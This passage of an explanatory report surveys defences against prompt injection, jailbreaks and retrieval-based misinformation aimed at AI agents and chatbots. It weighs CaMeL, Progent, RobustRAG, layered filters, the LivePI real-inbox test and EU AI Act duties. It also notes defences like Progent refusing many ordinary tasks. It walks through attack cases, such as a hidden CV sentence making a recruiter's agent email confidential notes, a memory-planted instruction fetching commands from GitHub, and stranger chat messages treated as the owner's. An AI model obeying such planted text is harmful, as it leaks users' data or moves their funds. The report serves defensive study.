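| Corrupting a comparison | Planted text makes the agent choose the highest price instead of the lowest | Little better than no defence |

The defences worked when an attacker needed a forbidden action, but mostly failed when the attacker needed only a false value in a permitted action. A CaMeL policy could block the changed account number because it would be labelled untrusted, but the policy would also block the genuine number on the same invoice.

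Progent's success against forbidden actions also came with a serious drawback, since it completed fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks. It took less time than the undefended agent, but mainly because it refused so many tasks early.

### An attacker who knows the rules

The tests of CaMeL and FIDES used attacks written in advance. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe wanted to know whether defences that operate outside the model also hold against an adaptive attacker. They compared several such systems on paper but attacked only Progent, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent.

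Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the list from the user's request and may extend it as the task proceeds. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with an adaptive attack that described the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved, to get the model to add it to the list. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the test three times.

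| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but it reduced the average share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The office results are not evidence for or against the defence, because the small model ignored the planted instructions even without it.

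The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not test an automated attacker that could search for better wording, or an attack that used only permitted actions. Their study has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds products on this kind of defence. The result is encouraging for Progent but gives no evidence of how CaMeL or FIDES would perform against a determined attacker.

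### Use in products

It is unclear whether any major product tracks values and checks them the way CaMeL and FIDES do. Microsoft has published FIDES's code and a tutorial, which makes adoption easier but does not show that its own assistants use the design. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits. A company could follow that advice with ordinary access controls.

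In Narisetty and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL also requires developers to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt a new planner. Progent is easier to add because it can sit between an unmodified agent and its tools, but this means it does not track where a value came from. None of these designs protects people who connect tools to an agent themselves. Willison advises them to avoid combining the three dangerous capabilities.

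## What defends against misinformation campaigns?

Limiting an agent's tools does little against a false claim, because the harm comes from an answer the agent is allowed to give. Suppose a campaign wants voters to believe that the polling station on Mill Road closes at six, when it closes at ten. Someone publishes the claim, a chatbot takes it in, and a voter reads it in the chatbot's answer. AI companies, publishers, search providers and readers each have some chance of stopping it along the way.

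### Refusals, bans and threat reports

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests from the operators of a misinformation campaign, close their accounts and publish what it has learned about the campaign. OpenAI does all three. A ban is mostly a nuisance to operators who can switch to another company's model. A public report may hinder them more, because it can help social media companies find the fake accounts they need to reach an audience.

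Refusals work less well against falsehoods than against weapons instructions, because a request for a polling station notice looks ordinary whether or not the closing time is correct. Even requests for misleading medical claims mostly succeeded once Yang, Tian and colleagues had tried a few common jailbreaks.

All these measures depend on the operator using a company's service. If the operator downloads an open model and runs it privately, the developer receives no requests to refuse and has no account to close. The operator also loses little persuasive power, since choosing among several drafts can make even a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one. OpenAI's reports list the operations it disrupted, but they can't show how many of those operators switched to another model instead of stopping.

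### Signed records and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording where an image, video, audio file or document came from. Suppose the council photographs its official notice about Mill Road with a camera that follows the standard. As C2PA explains, the process works like this:

1. The camera writes a record of when and how it took the picture. Editing software can later add its own entries, including any use of AI.
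2. The camera computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and puts it in the record. Any change to the file, however small, would produce a different hash.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret key.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

If a campaigner changes "ten" to "six" in the photograph, the hashes no longer match. But the campaigner can also delete the record, which leaves a picture with no history. The standard therefore allows a publisher to add an invisible watermark, a pattern that software can detect and use to find a stored copy of the record. A fingerprint serves a similar purpose without changing the image. Software computes it from the picture's content and looks for a match in a database.

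None of this establishes that the content is true, as C2PA says explicitly. A campaigner could print a false notice and photograph it with a signing camera, and the valid record would correctly show that the camera took the picture. Similarly, a label saying that AI made an image doesn't show that its content is false, since the council might use AI to design a notice with the right time on it.

Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026) outlines ways to make such records more reliable, including protected hardware in the devices that create them. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, the team modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave what the report calls high-confidence authentication, which requires either a valid record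 that matches the content or a watermark that leads to such a record. Microsoft recommends that public tools display only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals, such as a possible fingerprint match, to forensic specialists.

Labels on AI-generated content help only if readers see them, and platforms apply them inconsistently, so a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is genuine. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a news industry standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but that significant gaps remained elsewhere. An earlier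 Indicator audit of 516 posts found that all five platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content.

Signed records also suit pictures better than the text that chatbots retrieve, because a sentence copied from a signed document into a web page loses its signature. Developers can watermark text by making a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect, but rewording weakens the pattern, and someone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out.

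### Filtering training data

Once a false page is online, a developer may collect it as training data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to keep such material out. Developers can restrict collection to reliable sources or remove problematic content from what they collect. Researchers are also working on methods that look specifically for poisoned data.

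Such filters should work better against a network that republishes the same articles on many domains than against an author who uses a model to write fresh text. The 2,000 false medical articles in the experiment by Alber and colleagues cost about $5 to write. If a filter removed 90% of such articles, an attacker could get 2,000 through by writing 20,000 for about $50, which is too little to deter anyone. The filter would still help, because 20,000 articles are harder to publish unnoticed.

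Filtering false claims out of training data is also harder than filtering out dangerous material. A developer can leave out detailed material on nerve agents without losing much that ordinary users need. But a model has to learn about vaccines to answer questions about them, so the filter must separate true pages from false ones on the same subject. A filter that removed every page containing a false claim would also remove the fact-checks that quote it.

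### Isolating each retrieved page

A chatbot that searches the web usually joins the pages it finds into a single input, so one planted page can affect what the model makes of all the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the pages apart. In its keyword version, the software works as follows:

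1. It retrieves ten pages.
2. It asks the model the user's question ten times, each time with only one of the pages. The model answers "I don't know" if the page has no relevant information.
3. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A word that appears 50 times in one answer still counts once.
4. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
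5. It asks the model the question again, this time with the remaining keywords and none of the pages.

For short factual questions, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers, the minimum is two, so one planted page cannot add a new keyword. The rule is weaker when few pages are relevant. With five answers, the minimum is one, so every keyword is kept.

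Multiple-choice questions need no keywords, because the software can simply count votes, and this version makes the guarantee easiest to explain. Suppose an attacker controls k′ of the k pages. The other k − k′ pages produce votes that the attacker cannot touch, since the model never reads two pages together. If the leading answer has v₁ of these votes and the next has v₂, the leader is certain to win whenever

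v₁ − v₂ > k′

because k′ pages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The attacker may know everything about the system and write anything at all on the planted pages, including instructions to the model, and the result will be the same.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten pages, one of them malicious, on 100 questions from each of several collections. On multiple-choice questions about current events, a small model, Mistral-7B, was right 81% of the time without an attack. They could prove that it would stay right on 71% of the questions whatever the attacker wrote. On short-answer questions, the keyword version was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval, but the proof covered only 38% of the questions.

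The proof is pessimistic because it has to hold against the best possible attack. When Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG by planting false statements, it got 72% of the short-answer questions right, compared with 16% for ordinary retrieval. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved pages. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, where it is hard to control most of the top results. They also require useful honest pages to outnumber malicious ones, noting that otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the pages alone. If five of ten pages are malicious, there is no guarantee. Newer work makes similar assumptions. The default test for *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with provable robustness, poisons one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down).

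### Five pages about Mill Road

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot when the polling station closes, and the chatbot retrieves five pages. The software gets an answer from each page separately and uses the most common one.

| Retrieved pages | Votes for ten | Votes for six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest pages and one planted page | 4 | 1 | Ten |
| Two honest pages, one planted page and two sites that copied it | 2 | 3 | Six |
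| The same five pages, with the copies counted as one source | 2 | 1 | Ten |
| The same again, but both honest pages also copied a single notice | 1 | 1 | Tie |

In the first case, the honest pages give ten a lead of four votes, and the attacker can add only one vote to the other side. In the second, they give it a lead of only two, and the false side has three votes, so the majority rule returns the wrong time. The campaign doesn't have to own all three pages, since two may be local newsletters that copied the claim in good faith, and their votes count the same.

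*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each page, but then finds a majority by using a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another and gives the model those pages in full. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked pages. The main guarantee covers cases in which at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes.

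Keeping the full text improves the answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten pages without an attack, it scored 81 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG. When an attacker planted instructions in the top-ranked page, the scores fell to 66, 78 and 60 respectively.

But ReliabilityRAG would also get Mill Road wrong in the second case, because the three false pages agree with one another and so form the largest consistent set. Ranking the two accurate pages first and second would not help, because ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to choose between sets of equal size.

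Search assistants often cite several pages that seem to confirm one another but all come from one source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, and found that 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original source. All 256 answers had passed a check for correctness, so the repetition did no harm here, but an assistant that treats copies as confirmation would also treat copies of a planted claim that way.

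Adding more models does not solve the problem if they read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that a group of agents sharing one feed still accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the decision was made by majority vote or by another model that judged their reports with access to the original material.

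### Counting origins and ranking sources

The third row of the table depends on the software recognising the copies. That is easy when the wording is identical, but a campaigner can have a model rewrite one claim in a hundred ways. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a proposed system for checking technical claims, uses shared authors, institutions and citation links to estimate how independent sources are, and gives less weight to those that seem connected. This information is available for academic papers but often missing from anonymous websites.

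Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether an answer's sources are independent and whether the answer properly handles any conflict between them. They then used the model's scores to train a search assistant. The share of answers that another model rated five or higher on a seven-point scale rose from 19% to 40%. The scale measures how well an answer uses its evidence, so an answer can score highly and still be false if its sources are false.

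Counting can't break the tie in the last row. A sensible person would ask which page comes from the council, since the council runs the polling station. Source ranking is meant to build this judgement into retrieval. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one such method, RAGRank, which scores pages partly by their source's authority.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that more than two decades of work against manipulation has made a high rank hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate ranks, so they do not rely on them. Each position seems right for some questions. A campaigner will struggle to outrank news agencies on a subject that thousands of pages cover, but hardly anyone has written about the polling station on Mill Road. In a data void like this, a planted page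 may rank first because it has almost no competition. The Pravda network may have had most of its effect in such voids.

A claim of authority is also easier to make than to check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh evidence differently depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirms that the source is real. A false page that begins "According to the council" may therefore benefit from a ranking meant to favour the council. Signed records could help, because a signature could prove that a notice about a polling station's closing time came from the council. It would not prove that the stated time is correct, but proof of origin is nearly as good for a question that the council has the authority to settle.

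### Warnings, fact-checks and prebunking

If the chatbot still answers "six", the last chance to stop the claim is to help the voter reject it. A warning is a notice that an answer may be wrong, while a fact-check is an explanation of what is wrong with a particular claim. Prebunking means teaching people in advance about methods of manipulation, such as fake experts or false choices, so that they can recognise these methods later.

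Most chatbot providers already display a general warning. Sadeddine and colleagues doubt it helps much, because users are likely to dismiss it as they do cookie banners. They put more hope in teaching people to check sources and treat a model's answers with caution, though they cite no trial that measures how much this helps.

Alertness alone may not be enough. A general warning leaves readers to judge what is false, which participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did badly. A fact-check is easier for them because it supplies the missing information, but someone must first have checked the claim. For an obscure local falsehood, a fact-check may not exist, for the same reason that there were few honest pages on the subject.

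Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, so it may help against a chatbot that spends 14 minutes arguing for a policy. It would not help a voter who is told the wrong closing time for the polls, because that claim uses no fake expert or emotional appeal that the voter could recognise.

Psychologists have mostly tested these measures on headlines, social media posts and short videos, where people see the suspicious item itself. A chatbot blends several sources into one fluent answer, so those results may not carry over. A useful trial would also have to measure belief in true claims. Suppose a warning reduces belief in a false answer from 40% of people to 30%, but also reduces belief in a true answer from 70% to 60%. The gap stays at 30 points, so people have become more suspicious but no better at telling the answers apart. Excessive distrust can also do harm. Sadeddine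 and colleagues cite a randomised study in which ChatGPT reasoned better about difficult medical cases than doctors who were using it, possibly because the doctors resisted its correct suggestions.

How long a defence lasts also matters, though more for some claims than others. Most of the models' effect in the persuasion experiments wore off within months, and a lesson in spotting manipulation might fade too. Fading is less of a problem for a correction about Mill Road, which only has to last until the polls close.

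The reasoning-level safeguards of error-focused governance are more promising against misinformation campaigns than against injection or jailbreaks, because an honest reader who looks for contrary evidence may find the council's notice. But the reflection steps that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose remain untested. There is better evidence for prompting models to be cautious. Omar and colleagues found that models accepted fewer invented medical details when given a cautionary prompt. The evidence so far supports using such safeguards as a modest help to people who have a reliable source to consult, but not relying on them when the sources themselves are unreliable.

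### Who decides which sources count?

A provider that ranks sources to keep out propaganda also influences what its users believe about unsettled questions. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that if language models become the main gateway to information, whoever controls them could manipulate opinion on a large scale. Their example is DeepSeek's model, which refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. They also note that search engine users can choose among several results, whereas a model gives a single answer.

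Robust retrieval raises the same concern even when the provider has no political aims. A majority rule rejects a claim that appears on only one page, whether that page is honest or planted. If a local reporter is the first to report that a flood has closed a polling station early, the software will reject her report until others repeat it.

The usual proposal is that providers should be open about how they rank sources and let people challenge the results. A chatbot could show which pages it used and which it set aside, and a publisher that had lost its ranking could ask for a human review. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large search engines to assess and reduce certain risks to society. Sadeddine and colleagues think it may also cover language models used for search, which would require their providers to consider the manipulation of opinion. They warn that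 enforcement may come too late to make much difference.

Openness and appeals both have drawbacks. Campaigners could learn what to imitate from a detailed account of the ranking rules, and an appeal about a polling station is worthless if the reviewer answers it after the election. Providers can reduce the number of disputed decisions by relying on rules that don't require a view on who is right, such as counting copies once and preferring the body responsible for a fact. These rules settle the closing time at Mill Road, but not whether coffee is bad for the heart, because independent and competent sources disagree about that.

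For such questions, an assistant can report the disagreement and say who holds each view. Zhao and colleagues reward this behaviour in training. Campaigners can exploit it too, because a planted story looks more respectable when a chatbot presents it as one side of a dispute, as chatbots sometimes did with Pravda pages. The provider still has to decide when a disagreement is real, and transparency and appeal only make that decision easier to contest.

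## How much protection do several layers give together?

Every defence measured so far lets some attacks through, so researchers and companies recommend using several at once. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### Three layers that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose an email assistant has three defences, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

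Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness all three layers share, such as a file format that none of them can read properly. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing the layers one at a time would give the same results as before. But of 1,000 attacks, 50 now get past every layer. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. If those failures are independent, an average of only about 0.14 of the 950 get past all three layers. The total is about 50 attacks in 1,000, or 5%, which is 50 times the rate for independent layers.

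In general, if each of n layers misses a share m of attacks, and a share s defeats all of them through a common weakness, then

share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))ⁿ

| Attacks that exploit a shared weakness | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

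Extra layers reduce only the second term of the formula. With a shared weakness of 5%, going from three layers to five makes almost no difference, while halving the shared weakness would halve the number of successful attacks. The 5% also applies only to a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time.

Independent layers have the drawback of blocking more harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and any one of them can block a request alone, together they block about 3% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when they all make the same mistakes.

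### What makes failures shared

Layers may share a base model. A developer might adapt one language model to serve as the assistant, the input filter and the output filter. If that model handles some kind of text badly, all three may do the same. Layers may also share training examples. If a team uses one collection of known attacks to train both the model's refusals and its filter, both may be weak against attacks unlike those in the collection.

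Some failures affect every layer because all the layers rely on the same information. For example, three models that read the same false page have no more evidence than one model does.

Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Wording that gets past a filter cannot change a policy written in ordinary code, like those in CaMeL. Even two classifiers can complement each other, as Anthropic found when it combined a probe with a separate classifier.

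Models from different developers also have different weaknesses. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li presented *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates the researchers treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against both GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

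If an attack in that scenario had to fool both Opus and GPT-5.4, it could succeed at most 7% of the time. This is a reason to use a checking model from another developer, though the evidence is indirect. Jain and colleagues tested each model as a defender alone, and a model may do better or worse when checking another model's work. The rates for this scenario are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for the other two.

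### Seven parts of an agent, four time scales

A developer has to decide where to put layers of defence before adding them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven parts, which it calls layers, and sorts attacks into four categories by how long they take to do harm. The first three cover attacks that work at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth covers harm that is not tied to sessions, such as a hidden trigger planted during training or a gradual change in behaviour.

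Seven parts and four time scales make 28 combinations. Chu sorted 116 papers into them and found no defence for seven.

| Part of the agent | Example of a threat | Time scales with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Jailbreak | Same session, later session, not tied to sessions |
| Planning and reasoning | Hijacked plan | None |
| Memory | False note | None |
| Tools | Indirect prompt injection | Not tied to sessions |
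| Communication between agents | One hijacked agent misleads others | Not tied to sessions |
| Outside software and tool servers | Compromised server | Later session, not tied to sessions |
| Governance | Logs that do not show who caused the harm | None |

The map is useful because it includes attacks that ordinary filters would not detect. In one incident Chu describes, agents sent email through a compromised server that blind-copied outgoing messages to the attacker. The attacker did not need to jailbreak the model or plant an instruction in anyone's inbox.

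The number of gaps is less certain than it looks. Chu says three of the seven combinations contain documented attacks, but elsewhere counts six papers on hidden triggers and similar attacks on trained models, which belong to a fourth combination. The other three may be empty because there is little to defend against. For example, Chu assigns an attack to "later session" only if it writes to the agent's memory, which few attacks on the trained model would do.

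A listed defence may also give little protection. Chu counted what defences are claimed to cover but did not measure how well they work. For attacks on tools that take effect in a later session, the only listed defence is a person who approves actions. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests any kind of attack with this delay, so there is no standard way to check claims of protection against them.

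Chu also offers a proof that a defence for one part of an agent cannot detect an attack on another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only one kind of data and that the attack appears only in another. Real attacks often cross this boundary, because an instruction in a tool's result becomes part of the text the model reads. To defend against indirect injection, Chu recommends a combination that includes StruQ (which works by training the model), an output filter, a sandbox and human confirmation of irreversible actions, but did not test it.

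### Where an attack can be interrupted

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide attacks into stages instead of dividing the agent into parts. They argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware, and they borrow the kill chain, the sequence of steps in an intrusion, from conventional security. They apply it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many of the 36 include each stage. The controls in the last column are examples.

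| Stage | What happens | Cases | A control that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | 36 | A filter on incoming text |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's restrictions | 33 | Training to ignore planted instructions |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for useful files and tools | 1 | Limits on what the agent can see |
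| Persistence | The text remains in memory or in stored documents | 17 | Approval before the agent saves a note |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker | 2 | A list of permitted web addresses |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 | Separate permissions for each program |
| Action on the objective | The agent steals data or does other harm | 36 | Limits on tools, or human approval |

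Some stages of an attack depend on others. Command and control requires persistence, because the agent has to keep fetching new commands from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly collect new commands from GitHub, a website for sharing code. Clearing the memory would have ended the attacker's control.

Attackers can also skip stages. A hidden sentence in a CV can make a recruiter's agent email confidential notes within a single session, so the attack needs neither persistence nor lateral movement. A company could have good controls at both stages and still leak the notes. Protection therefore depends on how many layers a particular attack has to pass, which may be far fewer than the company has installed.

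Attacks have grown longer, from two or three stages in 2023 to five in several cases from 2025 and 2026. At least 21 of the 36 attacks had four or more stages, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction puts the number at no fewer than 15, but the paper's list of cases supports the higher figure. Longer attacks give defenders more chances to interrupt them, though the extra stages also let attackers do more damage. Brodt and colleagues recommend defences at every stage and review existing ones, but their model of attack stages is a way to plan a defence and doesn't measure how much protection a given combination provides.

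### PromptGuard's four layers

Alzahrani (2026), in *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*, built and tested a complete stack. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A list of suspicious phrases and a small classifier screen the user's text. If either flags it, the software blocks the request.
2. The software labels the developer's instructions and the user's text separately.
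3. After the main model answers, a second language model checks whether the answer follows the developer's instructions.
4. The software rewrites answers that are acceptable but badly phrased, for example by turning medical advice into general information.

In tests with GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 2, the four layers together reduced the attack success rate from 28.1% to 4.5%. That is a reduction of about 84%, although the paper's headline figure is 67%. Alzahrani says that one layer, which rewrites answers, did not directly lower the success rate, so the direct reduction came from the other three.

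The results for individual layers give a rough check on whether the layers fail independently. The initial screening missed about 7% of malicious prompts. Labelling the text reduced the attack success rate to about 60% of its previous level. The checking model missed 15% to 18% of bad answers. Independent layers with these rates would have reduced the success rate from 28.1% to about 0.2%, less than a twentieth of the 4.5% that Alzahrani measured.

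Shared weaknesses could explain this gap, but so could differences between the tests. Alzahrani tested each layer on different material, then tested the whole stack on new attacks, which may have been harder. Knowing which layers each successful attack passed would help settle the question, but the paper does not report this.

The layers in this design could fail together because the checking model, GPT-4-turbo, was closely related to one of the models it checked. Alzahrani warns that a checking model may inherit biases from its base model, and recommends using several checkers with different designs. In simulated multi-turn conversations, 14.3% of attacks succeeded, about three times the rate in the main test.

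Alzahrani reports that the stack made answers 7.2% slower, which is surprisingly little for a system that uses a second large model to check them. The initial screening had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. If this is the share of harmless requests it flags, the screening would block about 42,000 of every million such requests.

### An agent with a real inbox and a real wallet

Most tests of agents use simulated tools, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real server, with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The researchers owned all the accounts. In 169 cases, they planted text or code meant to make the agent do one of five things, such as switch off the firewall, forward a summary of private email or transfer cryptocurrency. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the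 researchers also checked for real effects such as sent emails.

They ran the cases with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Where the attack arrived | Cases | Success against the most resistant model | Success against the least resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| File on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 50% |
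| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

The group-chat result is an example of a shared failure. OpenClaw's software gave messages from anyone in a group chat the same label as messages from the agent's owner. All five models, each from a different developer, therefore received a stranger's instruction labelled as the owner's and followed it every time. Replacing one model with another would not have helped, but correcting the label might have.

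The overall rates also depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers included. Opus had the lowest rate, and 15 of the 18 successful attacks against it came through group chats. With 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, its overall rate would have been about 26% instead of 10.7%.

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers to the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex. The first searches incoming text for patterns typical of injections. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The decision depends on what the call would do and whether the agent has recently handled sensitive data. With both layers, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

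The paper reports only this combined result, so each layer's contribution is unknown. For the test, the researchers also wrote seven extra rules on matters such as wallets, firewall settings and email, which closely match the attackers' goals. They say that adding these rules brought the attack success rate to zero, but they give no figure for the defence without them. They then reran the same attacks without adapting them to the defence. The zero rate also counts actions sent for human review as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer would reject them.

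To measure how much the defence disrupted normal work, Zhao and colleagues gave the defended agent 123 ordinary tasks. It made 899 tool calls, of which the rules sent eight for review and blocked one. These nine interruptions affected only 1% of the calls, but could have affected up to 7% of the tasks. The results do not show how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence. The researchers expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive material, because their extra rules did not cover many of the tools used in these tasks.

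The paper describes the defence as tailored to its benchmark and does not claim general protection. The results are good evidence that simple rules can stop known harmful actions without constant interruptions, but much weaker evidence about how the rules would hold up against an attacker who knows them.

### After the attacker's first turn

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues shows that measured attack success can depend heavily on when the test stops. The attacking model sees how the defender responded and can change its approach, for up to 15 rounds. Depending on the defender, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

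Repeated attempts alone would explain some of this increase, since a 1% chance per round becomes about 14% over 15 independent rounds. To measure how much adaptation adds, a study would also have to give an attacker 15 attempts without showing it the responses.

The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, which is realistic for an assistant that handles each email separately. But this leaves out a useful layer of defence, since an operator who noticed several failed attacks from one sender could block the next. On the other hand, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with only one automated attacker can miss many weaknesses.

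Published defences have often done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the twelve defences they tested more than 90% of the time. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues warned in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks do not mean that prompt injection is solved.

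### What a credible test must report

Testers should report what the attacker knew. Chu distinguishes attackers who can only observe a system's inputs and outputs, those who also know its design, and those with full access to the model. When a system has several layers, it also matters whether the attacker practised against all of them together. Attacks developed against the model alone may fail at a filter only because the attacker had never tried to get past it.

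Researchers should report every attack success rate with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could see the results and change the attack. They should give the rate after one attempt and after many, both for each scenario and on average, because a low average can hide a scenario in which the attack always succeeds. Reporting the time and money each success took would help readers judge who could carry out the attack.

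Defences can require extra computing, cause delays and take up reviewers' time. They can also make the model less useful. The best way to measure this loss is to compare benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without the defence. The rate of blocked tool calls is a weaker measure, because even when it is low, one blocked call can make a long task fail.

Tests of a layered defence should also include results after each layer is added. The invented figures below use the earlier example, in which each layer misses 10% of attacks and 5% of attacks get past every layer. All 1,000 attacks succeed against the undefended system.

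| Defences in place | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Ordinary tasks completed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Input filter | 100 | 82% | 1.1 |
| Input filter and output checker | 53 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Input filter, output checker and action checker | 50 | 71% | 2.0 |

The output checker misses only 10% of attacks in general, but it misses 53 of the 100 that get past the input filter, which strongly suggests that the two layers share a weakness. The action checker also misses 10% of attacks in general, so if its failures were independent of the other layers' failures, it would let through only about five of those 53 attacks. It stops only three of them, and it lowers usefulness by nine percentage points.

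## Who is responsible for attacks under current standards and laws?

Few companies have a legal duty to test their defences against attackers. European Union law already requires the makers of the most powerful models to do so. From December 2027, it will also require systems used for certain sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications, to be resistant to attack. The main American and international standards are voluntary. Nearly all these laws and standards cover attacks, but usually separately from mistakes, in a different paragraph, list or publication.

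### Two paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets out how accurate, robust and secure a "high-risk" AI system must be. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with backups and fail-safe plans.

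Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. *Recital 76* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls the attackers "malicious third parties".

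The duty to resist attackers is the more strictly worded of the two, because paragraph 5 omits "as possible". However, the paragraph requires only measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Without that qualification, no provider could comply, since nobody has found a defence that stops every injection.

The Act treats systems for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so paragraph 5 applies to the agent that ranks CVs. The paragraph does not name prompt injection, but it fits an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, because the applicant is an outsider who alters the ranking by exploiting a weakness in the system.

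A jailbreak fits less well. A recruiter who prompts the agent to reject older applicants against its rules, for example, is an authorised user and not obviously a third party. A provider could still have to guard against this, because the listed measures cover inputs designed to cause a mistake, whoever writes them.

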